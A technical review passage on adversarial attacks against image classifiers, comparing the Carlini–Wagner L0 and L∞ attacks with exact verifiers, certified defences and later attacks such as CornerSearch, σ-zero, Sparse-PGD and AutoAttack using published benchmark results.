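It is also unclear which attack the study measured. The paper gives the general formula, a distance plus c times the attack loss, and says the authors used an attack designed for L2 with L1 and L∞ instead, but it does not explain how they adapted it. Carlini and Wagner had found that putting the L∞ distance straight into that formula makes descent oscillate. If the study used the falling threshold instead, steps of 10% alone could leave the result up to 11% too high. The study did not test the L0 attack.

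### A proved gain from adversarial training

For 35 combinations of image and target, Reluplex found the L∞ minimum on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but the increase is 323%.) Unlike a gain measured with a particular attack, this gain holds against every possible L∞ attack on those 35 cases.

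The Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have given nearly the same result. Its average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Both distances were too large by a similar percentage, so most of the error cancelled out in the ratio. That similarity also suggests that adversarial training had made the network harder to fool, and had not just hidden the gradient from the attack.

The gain was uneven. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the minimum smaller, by 12.8% on average.

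Reluplex also finished far more runs on the adversarially trained network, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. They counted how many ReLUs switched state between the original image and the adversarial one and found no significant difference between the networks. That count may miss the relevant property, since Tjeng and colleagues later found that solving time depends largely on how many ReLUs could switch anywhere within the permitted distance.

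### Larger tests with integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues made exact verification 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They represent each ReLU by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The first and third conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when a = 1. A mixed-integer solver searches the values of a. Many ReLUs need no such variable, because the limits on the pixels already keep them always on or always off. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only 121 on average could switch when no pixel could change by more than 0.1.

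This speed let Tjeng and colleagues check whole test sets. On one robustly trained network, projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel produced an error rate of 39.2% on MNIST digits, including those the network already got wrong. The true figure was 49.0%, so the attack missed a fifth of the vulnerable digits. On a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, the attack's figure at that limit was 4.1% and the true figure was 4.4%.

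Faster verifiers that use approximations can prove lower bounds on the smallest possible change, but on ordinary networks these were much looser than the attacks' upper bounds. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best proven L∞ lower bound was less than half the true minimum.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) used Tjeng's program for a much larger test of L∞ attacks. They attacked about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine small networks per dataset, and left out cases where the solver could not determine the minimum. With thorough settings, the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance was 17.5% above the minimum on MNIST and 10.7% above it on CIFAR-10. The attack came within one brightness level of the minimum for 48% of MNIST images and 90% of CIFAR-10 images. The closest result from a pool of seven attacks was 2% to 4% above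 the minimum on average.

This study clearly tested its own implementation of the falling-threshold attack, since its settings list a threshold that starts at 1 and falls by 5% at a time on MNIST and 1% at a time on CIFAR-10. These steps can account for an excess of at most 5.3% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10, so most of the measured gap must come from descent failing to find solutions that existed.

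The attack was not consistently better or worse than other attacks. On MNIST, projected gradient descent came closer to the minimum than this attack did, at 11% above it, but on CIFAR-10 it was further away, at 19%. The networks had at most 80,000 parameters, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only 32% to 56% of images correctly, so the percentages may not hold for modern classifiers.

### Why the fewest pixels are hard to find

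Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), who introduced the later L0 attack *σ-zero*, describe finding the smallest L0 perturbation as NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove NP-hardness for ReLU networks with black-and-white inputs. They show that any fast method for finding the smallest perturbation could also be used to quickly solve vertex cover, a well-known hard problem.

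The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of points in a graph that includes at least one end of every line. It becomes an attack problem if each point is a black pixel and each line is a ReLU that computes max(1 − p − q, 0), where p and q are the pixels at its two ends. The ReLU outputs 1 while both pixels are black and 0 once either is white. If the network changes its answer when these outputs add up to less than 1, the attacker has to change at least one pixel on every line, and turning those pixels white is enough. The fewest pixels that fool the network are therefore the smallest vertex cover.

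The pixels interact here, because once one end of a line is white, whitening the other end has no further effect on that line. Pixels don't interact this way in a linear classifier, and Barceló and colleagues prove that ranking them then gives the exact answer quickly. Ranking also gives the exact answer in the two-pixel problem that the L0 attack gets wrong.

The problem is also NP-hard for norms other than L0. Marro and Lombardi prove that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a successful L∞ perturbation of a given size exists is NP-complete, and they extend the result to L1 and L2. These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a trained network.

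Another difficulty with L0 is that the permitted images do not form a convex set. An attacker allowed to change one pixel can change pixel A or pixel B, but the image halfway between the two results differs from the original in both pixels. A direct check has to treat every set of pixels separately. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, count 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels in an MNIST digit and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six.

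### Proofs about a few changed pixels

Verifiers reduce this number by checking larger blocks of pixels. If no change to pixels 1, 2 and 3 can fool the network, then no change to any two of them can either. If an image has seven pixels and the attacker can change two, seven well-chosen blocks of three cover all 21 pairs. When the verifier can't prove that a block is safe, it splits the block into smaller ones, and it passes the smallest blocks to an exact solver. Shapira and colleagues found better ways to choose the blocks, which made the proofs 5.1 times faster on average for five-pixel changes.

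Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, improved the check on each block. They proved that the smallest convex set containing all the permitted images is the overlap of the box of valid pixel values and a stretched version of the L1 ball. For a linear function, the largest effect of changing t pixels is the sum of the t largest individual effects.

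In the four-pixel problem, the pixels have individual effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the attack needs a total of 5. With a budget of one pixel, the exact bound is 4, so no attack can succeed. A verifier that used only the box would allow all four pixels to change, get a bound of 10 and fail to rule out an attack. With a budget of two pixels, the exact bound is 4 + 3 = 7, while the stretched L1 ball alone gives 2 × 4 = 8. On the hardest benchmarks, the exact bound made the verifier about three times faster.

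*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent of these verifiers, which also groups cases by how many of the changed pixels must lie in a chosen set. Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero and left out the images for which it found an adversarial example within the budget. They then tried to prove the remaining images safe, with a limit of 30 minutes each for most networks. On 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, the verifier succeeded in all 940 cases at three pixels, 839 of 849 at four, 641 of 740 at five and 367 of 646 at six.

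These counts can also be used to check whether σ-zero, an L0 attack, found the true minimum. The number of cases falls from 940 to 849 because σ-zero's best result was four pixels in 91 of them. The verifier had proved all 91 safe at three pixels, so four was the true minimum every time. By the same reasoning, σ-zero found the true minimum in at least 99 of the 109 cases where it needed five pixels.

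The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack appears never to have been compared with the true minimum, although such a test now looks feasible on small networks. On MNIST, the attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels for the easiest wrong class. Current verifiers can't check that many pixels for most images, but they could check the images where the attack needs six or fewer. There is already some evidence that its counts are too high. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) compared it with several other methods on 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the study's own method changed the fewest pixels, 2.62 on average. That figure is also an upper bound, so the true minimum could be lower.

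### Classifiers built to allow proofs

Certified L0 defences avoid the search by changing the classifier. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide all but a few randomly chosen pixels, classify what remains, repeat this many times, and take the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the classifications in which a changed pixel is visible.

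If this happens in a share Δ of the votes, a winning class with more than 50% + Δ of the votes keeps its majority whatever the attacker does. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports how many MNIST digits this method can certify against any change to 25 pixels. The values of Δ below follow from counting the possible selections.

| Pixels left visible | Δ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
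|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 28% | 75.0% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 39% | 86.3% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 48% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 56% | 93.2% | 0% |

Showing more pixels makes the classifier more accurate but lets the attacker influence more votes. With 25 visible pixels, Δ exceeds 50%, so even a unanimous vote can't rule out a successful attack.

Smaller budgets are more practical to certify. Levine and Feizi's median certificate was 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. When they attacked their MNIST classifier, the median digit withstood changes of up to 31 pixels, far more than the 8 they could prove. The certificates are also probabilistic, because they rely on a random sample of votes. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a classifier, Box-NN, whose certificates hold with certainty.

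## Comparisons with later attacks

Exact verification works only on small networks and, for L0, only when the attacker changes a few pixels. On larger networks, researchers can practically test an attack by checking whether another attack fools the same network with a smaller change to the same image. Two studies ran the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on CIFAR-10 alongside newer attacks and reported very different results for it. One reported an average of about 17 changed pixels, while the other reported 603 changed colour values, which is at least 201 pixels.

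### CornerSearch and SparseFool

Croce and Hein (2019) reported the lower count in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the CornerSearch attack. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and counted the changed pixels. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's prediction to any wrong class. The table gives the success rate, mean pixel count and median pixel count, in that order.

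| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 87.9%, 46.0, 44 | 100%, 16.6, 11 |
| JSMA | 99.6%, 83.9, 46 | 100%, 54.5, 47 |
| SparseFool | 100%, 19.4, 12 | 100%, 16.1, 12 |
| Pointwise Attack | 92.4%, 8.8, 8 | 100%, 4.6, 3 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4%, 9.2, 7 | 99.6%, 2.8, 2 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack again beat JSMA easily and roughly matched SparseFool, but its median of 11 pixels was more than five times CornerSearch's. The Pointwise Attack also starts from an image that already fools the model and reduces the number of changed pixels. Its median was 3 with ten restarts, even though it uses only the model's outputs. The Carlini–Wagner attack's higher counts are therefore probably due to its choice of which pixels to freeze, since working down from a large set of pixels doesn't explain them.

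The MNIST result is harder to believe. In 2017 the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled its network on every digit, and even the hardest wrong class took only 33 pixels on average. In Croce and Hein's test, it failed on 12% of digits and changed 46 pixels on the rest. The networks differ, but CornerSearch fooled Croce and Hein's with a median of seven pixels, so that network can't have been very robust. They took the Carlini–Wagner attack from the CleverHans library, and a problem with that code or its settings seems a more likely cause.

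CornerSearch needs no gradients. It first tries changing each pixel alone, to each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1 (or to black and white in a grey image). For a CIFAR-10 image that means 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 trials. If none of them fools the network, it ranks the trials by how far each one moved the logits towards a wrong class and starts combining the best 100. It picks trial i from the ranked list with probability

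P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N², with N = 100,

so it picks the top trial 1.99% of the time and the last one 0.01%. It tests 1,000 random pairs for each class, then 1,000 triples, and so on up to 50 pixels, and stops at the first success.

CornerSearch solves the two-pixel problem that the L0 attack gets wrong, because turning pixel B white is one of the single-pixel changes it tries first. A bad early choice can't trap it either, since it draws each combination of pixels independently. But it ranks each pixel by the effect of changing that pixel alone, so it could miss a pair that works only when both pixels are changed.

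Croce and Hein left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of their test on large images, apparently because it was too slow. The test used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. CornerSearch fooled the network on 93% of 89 images, changing a median of 50 pixels. SparseFool succeeded every time and ran about 55 times faster, but it changed a median of 101 pixels.

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, had made speed their main aim. Their attack treats the network as linear near the image and solves an L1 problem:

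1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary between two classes.
2. Compute the slope of the logit difference there, which gives each colour value a weight.
3. Change the colour value with the largest weight until the image reaches the linear boundary or the value reaches its limit. If it reaches its limit, move on to the next largest weight.
4. If the network still gives the original answer, start again from the new image.

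In the toy problem with four black pixels, where w = (4, 3, 2, 1) and w·δ has to reach 5, the first pixel would have to rise by 1.25 on its own. It stops at 1, so the second pixel rises to 0.33 to make up the rest, and the attack finds the true L0 minimum of two pixels. In the A and B problem, it fails just as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. It changes A first because A has the larger weight, and then has to change B as well.

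An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether its search respects the range of valid pixel values. An L1 version of DeepFool that ignored this range fooled an ImageNet network almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped its images to the valid range, the success rate dropped to 13%.

*SparseFool: A Few Pixels Make a Big Difference* compared its attack with JSMA and a one-pixel attack but not with the Carlini–Wagner attack. On Inception v3, SparseFool changed a median of 0.14% of the pixels, or about 125 at the network's usual resolution. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 average for the same network was 48 pixels when any wrong class counted as success. The images and the type of average differ, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that SparseFool found sparser changes. SparseFool was faster, taking 5 seconds per image, compared with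 the ten minutes that *Feature Squeezing* measured for the L0 attack with a chosen target.

Modas and colleagues also used SparseFool for an early test of whether L∞ adversarial training protects against sparse changes. On CIFAR-10, such training raised the median share of changed pixels from 1.27% to 2.44%. They call this increase slight. It nearly doubles the number of pixels the attack has to change, but that number is still only about 25.

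### Choosing pixels and changes together

A common criticism of the L0 attack is that it chooses pixels in one step and computes their changes in another, and *AutoAdversary* (2022) makes the same criticism of most sparse attacks. This is only partly fair to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which recomputes the remaining changes and ranks the pixels again after every freeze. Separating the steps does harm mainly because the attack can't unfreeze a pixel.

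Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, make both decisions in one optimisation. They write the change to colour value i as rᵢGᵢ, where rᵢ is the size of the change and Gᵢ is a switch, and solve

minimise Σ(rᵢGᵢ)² + λ · (attack loss) subject to ΣGᵢ = k and every Gᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Here k is the number of values the attack may change, and λ has the same role as c. Gradient descent can't optimise a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so the method replaces the last condition with two smooth ones. Every Gᵢ must lie between 0 and 1, and Σ(Gᵢ − ½)² must equal n/4, where n is the number of colour values. Each term in the sum is at most ¼, so the sum can reach n/4 only if every Gᵢ is 0 or 1.

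Fan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with nine wrong classes for each. The table gives averages over all those classes. The times come from their supplement.

| Attack | Dataset | Success | Colour values changed | L2 distance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 603 | 0.81 | 11 |
| Factorisation | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 539 | 0.44 | 63 |
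| SparseFool | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 553 | 1.04 | 0.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | ImageNet | 100% | 70,885 | 1.12 | 319 |
| Factorisation | ImageNet | 100% | 56,218 | 0.72 | 1,139 |
| SparseFool | ImageNet | 80.6% | 59,940 | 1.22 | 17 |

Fan and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack first and used its average number of changed pixels to set the budgets of the other attacks, so the table doesn't show which attack can change the fewest pixels. At a similar count, the factorisation attack makes much smaller changes but takes four to six times as long.

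The baseline count in this study is also far too high. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same general design, Carlini and Wagner needed to change 13 pixels, or at most 39 colour values. On ImageNet they needed to change 410 pixels, or at most 1,230 values, whereas this study reports 70,885.

Two other results suggest that the attack stopped long before it had frozen all the pixels it could. On CIFAR-10 it changed 614 values for the easiest wrong class and 598 for the hardest, although an attack that minimised the count should have changed fewer for the easiest. On an adversarially trained network, its L2 distance rose almost sixfold, to 4.75, while the count rose only from 603 to 607. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 result is a much better guide to what the L0 attack can do.

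In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) also separate a change's size from its position. They train a second network to produce both at once, using the Carlini–Wagner loss to evaluate its output. After training, the network makes an adversarial image in 6 milliseconds without computing a gradient. They mainly wanted to fool models the attacker has never seen. Their images fooled such a model 64% of the time with 0.46% of the pixels changed, while an earlier greedy attack succeeded 15% of the time with 0.67% changed.

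### σ-zero

σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, is the strongest documented successor to the L0 attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a complete L2 optimisation before each round of freezing pixels, whereas σ-zero optimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed pixels and removes small changes at every step.

The substitute is

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

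The smooth count scores a change of 0.5 as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and it has the gradient that the true count lacks. The L2 solution to the four-pixel problem is (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17). Shrinking its last entry to 0.01 leaves the true count at four but lowers the smooth count from 3.95 to 3.08. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and very slight for large ones, so descent pushes small changes towards zero and mostly leaves large ones alone. Descent on the squared L2 distance instead reduces large changes the most and has little effect on small ones.

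The full objective is

minimise L(x + δ) + ℓ̂₀(δ)/d,

where d is the number of colour values and L is the Carlini–Wagner margin for the correct class, cut off at zero, plus 1 if the model is still right. No trade-off constant appears. While the attack is failing, L is at least 1. After it succeeds, L is 0 and the remaining term is always below 1. Every successful image therefore scores better than every failed one, and the attack avoids the search over c that takes up much of the Carlini–Wagner attack's time. The extra 1 has no effect on the direction of any step, since Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero.

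Each step of the attack works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a gradient step and clip the pixels to between 0 and 1. The step size starts at 1, the whole brightness range, and shrinks over the run.
3. Set every change smaller than a sparsity threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. If the image fools the model, raise the threshold by 1% of the step size. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
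5. Keep the image if it is the sparsest success so far.

On the four-pixel problem, the first four steps go as follows.

| Step | Sparsity threshold | Changes | w·δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0) | 7.25 | succeeds with 3 pixels |
| 2 | 0.31 | (0.87, 0.45, 0, 0) | 4.85 | fails |
| 3 | 0.30 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 8.00 | succeeds with 3 pixels |
| 4 | 0.31 | (0.87, 0.87, 0, 0) | 6.12 | succeeds with 2 pixels |

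The third pixel drops out in the second step, returns in the third and drops out again in the fourth. By then, the second pixel has changed enough that the third pixel is no longer needed. The Carlini–Wagner attack would have stopped at the failure in the second step.

σ-zero can restore a value that it has set to zero, but not throughout the run. The value must exceed the threshold after a single step, or the attack sets it to zero again. If the threshold stayed near 0.3, the step size would be too small for this in roughly the last third of the run. From then on σ-zero, too, would only remove values, unless repeated failures had lowered the threshold.

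#### How it compares

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with up to 1,000 steps per image. The table shows results for five of the attacks on one robust CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples and extra data.

| Attack | Median values changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.73 |
| Brendel–Bethge, from an adversarial start | 16 | 4.68 |
| FMN | 26 | 0.59 |
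| PDPGD | 63 | 0.64 |
| EAD | 90 | 1.92 |

These numbers count colour values, of which each image has 3,072, not pixels. Eleven values could belong to as few as four pixels or as many as eleven, so the numbers can't be compared directly with Croce and Hein's pixel counts. The medians also cover the whole test set, including images the model already gets wrong, which are counted as needing no change. The test did not include the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, so it doesn't show how that attack compares with σ-zero.

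All five attacks eventually succeeded on every image, but Brendel–Bethge did so only when Cinà and colleagues supplied a starting image that the model already misclassified. The attack starts from such an image, usually far from the original, and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original. When it had to find its own starting image, it succeeded on only 14.7% of images. Its steps are also slow on large inputs. On an undefended ImageNet model, it took 232 seconds per image and changed a median of 7 values, while σ-zero took 1.2 seconds and changed 5.

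The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack adjusts a limit on the size of the perturbation as it runs, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. This limit resembles the falling threshold in the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack, except that it can also rise and it changes after every gradient step. FMN uses the same procedure for every distance and has no part designed specifically for L0. EAD's high L0 count is expected, since it minimises L1.

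Cinà and colleagues also tested σ-zero with parts removed. With the smooth count but no thresholding, the attack changed nearly all of the 3,072 values, most of them very slightly. The complete attack changed a median of 32 on the same model. Thresholding is needed because the slope of the smooth count vanishes at zero, so descent shrinks the changes without ever making them exactly zero. Adjusting the threshold during the run seems to matter less.

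The exact verification described earlier also supports σ-zero on small networks.

### Searching within a pixel budget

Other recent attacks fix in advance the number of pixels they can change, k, and look for any such change that fools the model. Croce and Hein's PGD₀ adapts projected gradient descent (PGD) to this task. It takes a gradient step on all the pixels, keeps the k pixels whose changes matter most and restores the rest. PGD₀ is fast, but it has to run again for each value of k, whereas one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the model's accuracy for every k.

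*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) objects that PGD₀ and CornerSearch both need a preset number of pixels, which can lead to unnecessary changes. This is true of PGD₀, but CornerSearch starts with one pixel and increases the number from there, so its preset number is only an upper limit.

According to *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), PGD₀ also tends to get stuck. The permitted images don't form a convex set, so the step that restores pixels often undoes what the gradient step achieved. Their attack, also called Sparse-PGD, gives every pixel a continuous importance score and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. It uses gradients to update both the scores and the colour changes. If the chosen set of pixels stays the same for three steps without success, it draws new scores at random.

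One version of Sparse-PGD addresses the problem of permanently frozen pixels by updating all pixels, weighted by importance. If it updated only the pixels in the current set, the others would have no useful colour change ready when they were later added. Zhong and Liu found that neither this version nor the one that updates only the current set was always better, so they run both.

They then add Sparse-RS, the random-swap attack, to form a package called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each of the three attacks gets up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as safe only if all three fail. Zhong and Liu count whole pixels, and the table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models when the attacker may change 20 of them.

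| What the model was trained to resist | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| L1 attacks | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| PGD₀ | 56.0% | 2.9% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Sparse-PGD | 86.1% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. The model trained against PGD₀ kept 56% accuracy against that attack but 2.4% against the full set of attacks.

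The last row shows that gradient attacks can overestimate a model's robustness. Sparse-PGD was the best gradient attack in the study, but it put this model's accuracy 20 points too high, as random swaps revealed. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients no longer point towards changes that would fool it. They did not include the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack in this comparison, but it relies on gradients throughout, so a high pixel count from it would be very weak evidence that a model like this is robust.

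Sparse-PGD's main advantage is speed. On 1,000 images, one version took 42 minutes, compared with 59 for Sparse-RS, 92 for SparseFool, 604 for CornerSearch and 750 for PGD₀. It also finds effective perturbations within a few steps, so Zhong and Liu could use it for adversarial training with 20 steps per batch. Sparse-RS with the same 20 steps was too weak to be useful for training.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with these attacks too, allowing 1,000 steps and counting colour values. When up to 24 values could be changed on the robust CIFAR-10 model above, σ-zero succeeded on 77% of images, Sparse-RS on 73%, each version of Sparse-PGD on 66% and PGD₀ on 38%. σ-zero led in nearly every test. The exceptions in the main tables were one MNIST model, where Sparse-RS led by less than a point at the smallest budget, and one CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, where a version of Sparse-PGD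 led by up to two points.

Each study's results favour its own attack, but the two studies use different rules. Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to choose whole pixels, where it can change all three colour values, and not to work under a limit on single colour values. The 1,000 steps used are also only a tenth of the 10,000 they recommend for a full evaluation. σ-zero looks better for finding the smallest change, and Sparse-AutoAttack for checking a model's reported accuracy at a given pixel budget.

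### Groups of pixels

Counting pixels ignores whether they are next to each other. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, let the user choose what to count. Their attack, ATOS, sorts the colour values into groups and minimises

Σ over groups of (1 − exp(−S/2σ²)), where S is the sum of the squared changes in the group.

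When σ is small, a group counts as roughly 1 if anything in it has changed and 0 if nothing has. If each group holds the red, green and blue values of one pixel, the formula counts changed pixels. If each group is a patch of neighbouring pixels, it favours compact marks over scattered dots. The patches overlap, so the attack can place a mark anywhere, not just on a fixed grid.

ATOS also has its own answer to the oscillation that led Carlini and Wagner to use a threshold for L∞. Heshmati and colleagues spread the gradient of the L∞ distance over all the large changes, giving each a weight proportional to

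exp(p(|δᵢ| − ‖δ‖∞)).

For changes of 0.50 and 0.46 with p = 50, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so one step reduces both. A larger p approximates the true maximum more closely but brings back the oscillation. The method needs no series of thresholds, but it needs a weight for the L∞ term. This weight is much like the constant c, which the threshold made less important. Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

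The patterns are meant partly as explanations. A compact patch that changes the model's answer shows which region of the image the model relied on, which scattered pixels rarely do.

### Why fixed budgets took over for L∞

For L∞, researchers mostly stopped looking for the smallest change and started measuring accuracy within a fixed limit. The usual tool is PGD. It starts from a random point within the limit ε and repeats

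δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ))),

where ℓ is the model's loss on the correct class, α is the step size and Π returns every change to between −ε and ε and every pixel to between 0 and 1.

In the four-pixel problem with a limit of 0.5, PGD with steps of 0.1 starting from the original image raises all four pixels together and succeeds on the fifth step. With a limit of 0.478, it stops at w·δ = 4.78 and fails. Each run shows only whether PGD succeeds within one limit, and it doesn't need a trade-off constant or a threshold schedule.

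Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs far fewer steps than the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack, which can take 53 rounds of up to 1,000 steps each. PGD can also search for the smallest change that works, by running for 20 steps at each of eight limits on the size of the change and halving the remaining interval each time. This locates the smallest change to within 1/256 of the starting interval in 160 steps. A careful test would use more steps and several random starts, but the difference would still be large. Of the two attacks, only PGD is practical for adversarial training, which attacks every batch of images.

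A shared limit also makes models easy to compare. Researchers commonly train and test CIFAR-10 models at an ε of 8/255, so each model gets a single accuracy figure. That figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy at other limits, such as 4/255 or 16/255.

PGD still requires the user to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack removes those choices. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with FAB and Square Attack, which are also in its L1 version. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

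AutoAttack uses a modified form of the Carlini–Wagner margin, called the difference of logits ratio loss. It divides the margin between the correct class and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 7, 3 and 2, where 7 belongs to the correct class, the ratio is 4/5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, leaves the ratio at 4/5, so the loss needs no adjustment for the change in scale.

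PGD does not necessarily find smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack. In Marro and Lombardi's comparison on small networks, neither attack came consistently closer to the smallest change that would fool the network. PGD became standard because it is simple, takes little compute and is suited to training. AutoAttack became standard because it makes it hard for a defender to run a weak test by accident.

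### Implementations and libraries

The same attack can perform very differently depending on its implementation, as EAD did in AttackBench. The benchmark, which has tested more than 100 gradient-based attacks, therefore ranks implementations separately. Cinà and colleagues report that, for L0, σ-zero performed well ahead of every competing implementation and close to the best result from all the attacks combined.

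SparseFool may have had the same problem in Cinà and colleagues' own experiments. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on 99% of images but changed a median of 3,070 of the 3,072 colour values. In Modas and colleagues' test on an adversarially trained network, it had changed 2.44% of the pixels. Differences between two CIFAR-10 models can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so the code or its settings probably does.

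Among general-purpose libraries, ART includes the Carlini–Wagner L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, Adversarial Library has the L2 and L∞ attacks, and Foolbox has only L2. Cinà and colleagues took many of the attacks they compared with σ-zero from Adversarial Library and Foolbox, which may be why their comparison left out the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack. Villalba's speech toolkit has the L0 and L∞ attacks, with the changes to pixel ranking and stopping rules described earlier. Carlini's original scripts remain the closest to the code used in the 2017 experiments.
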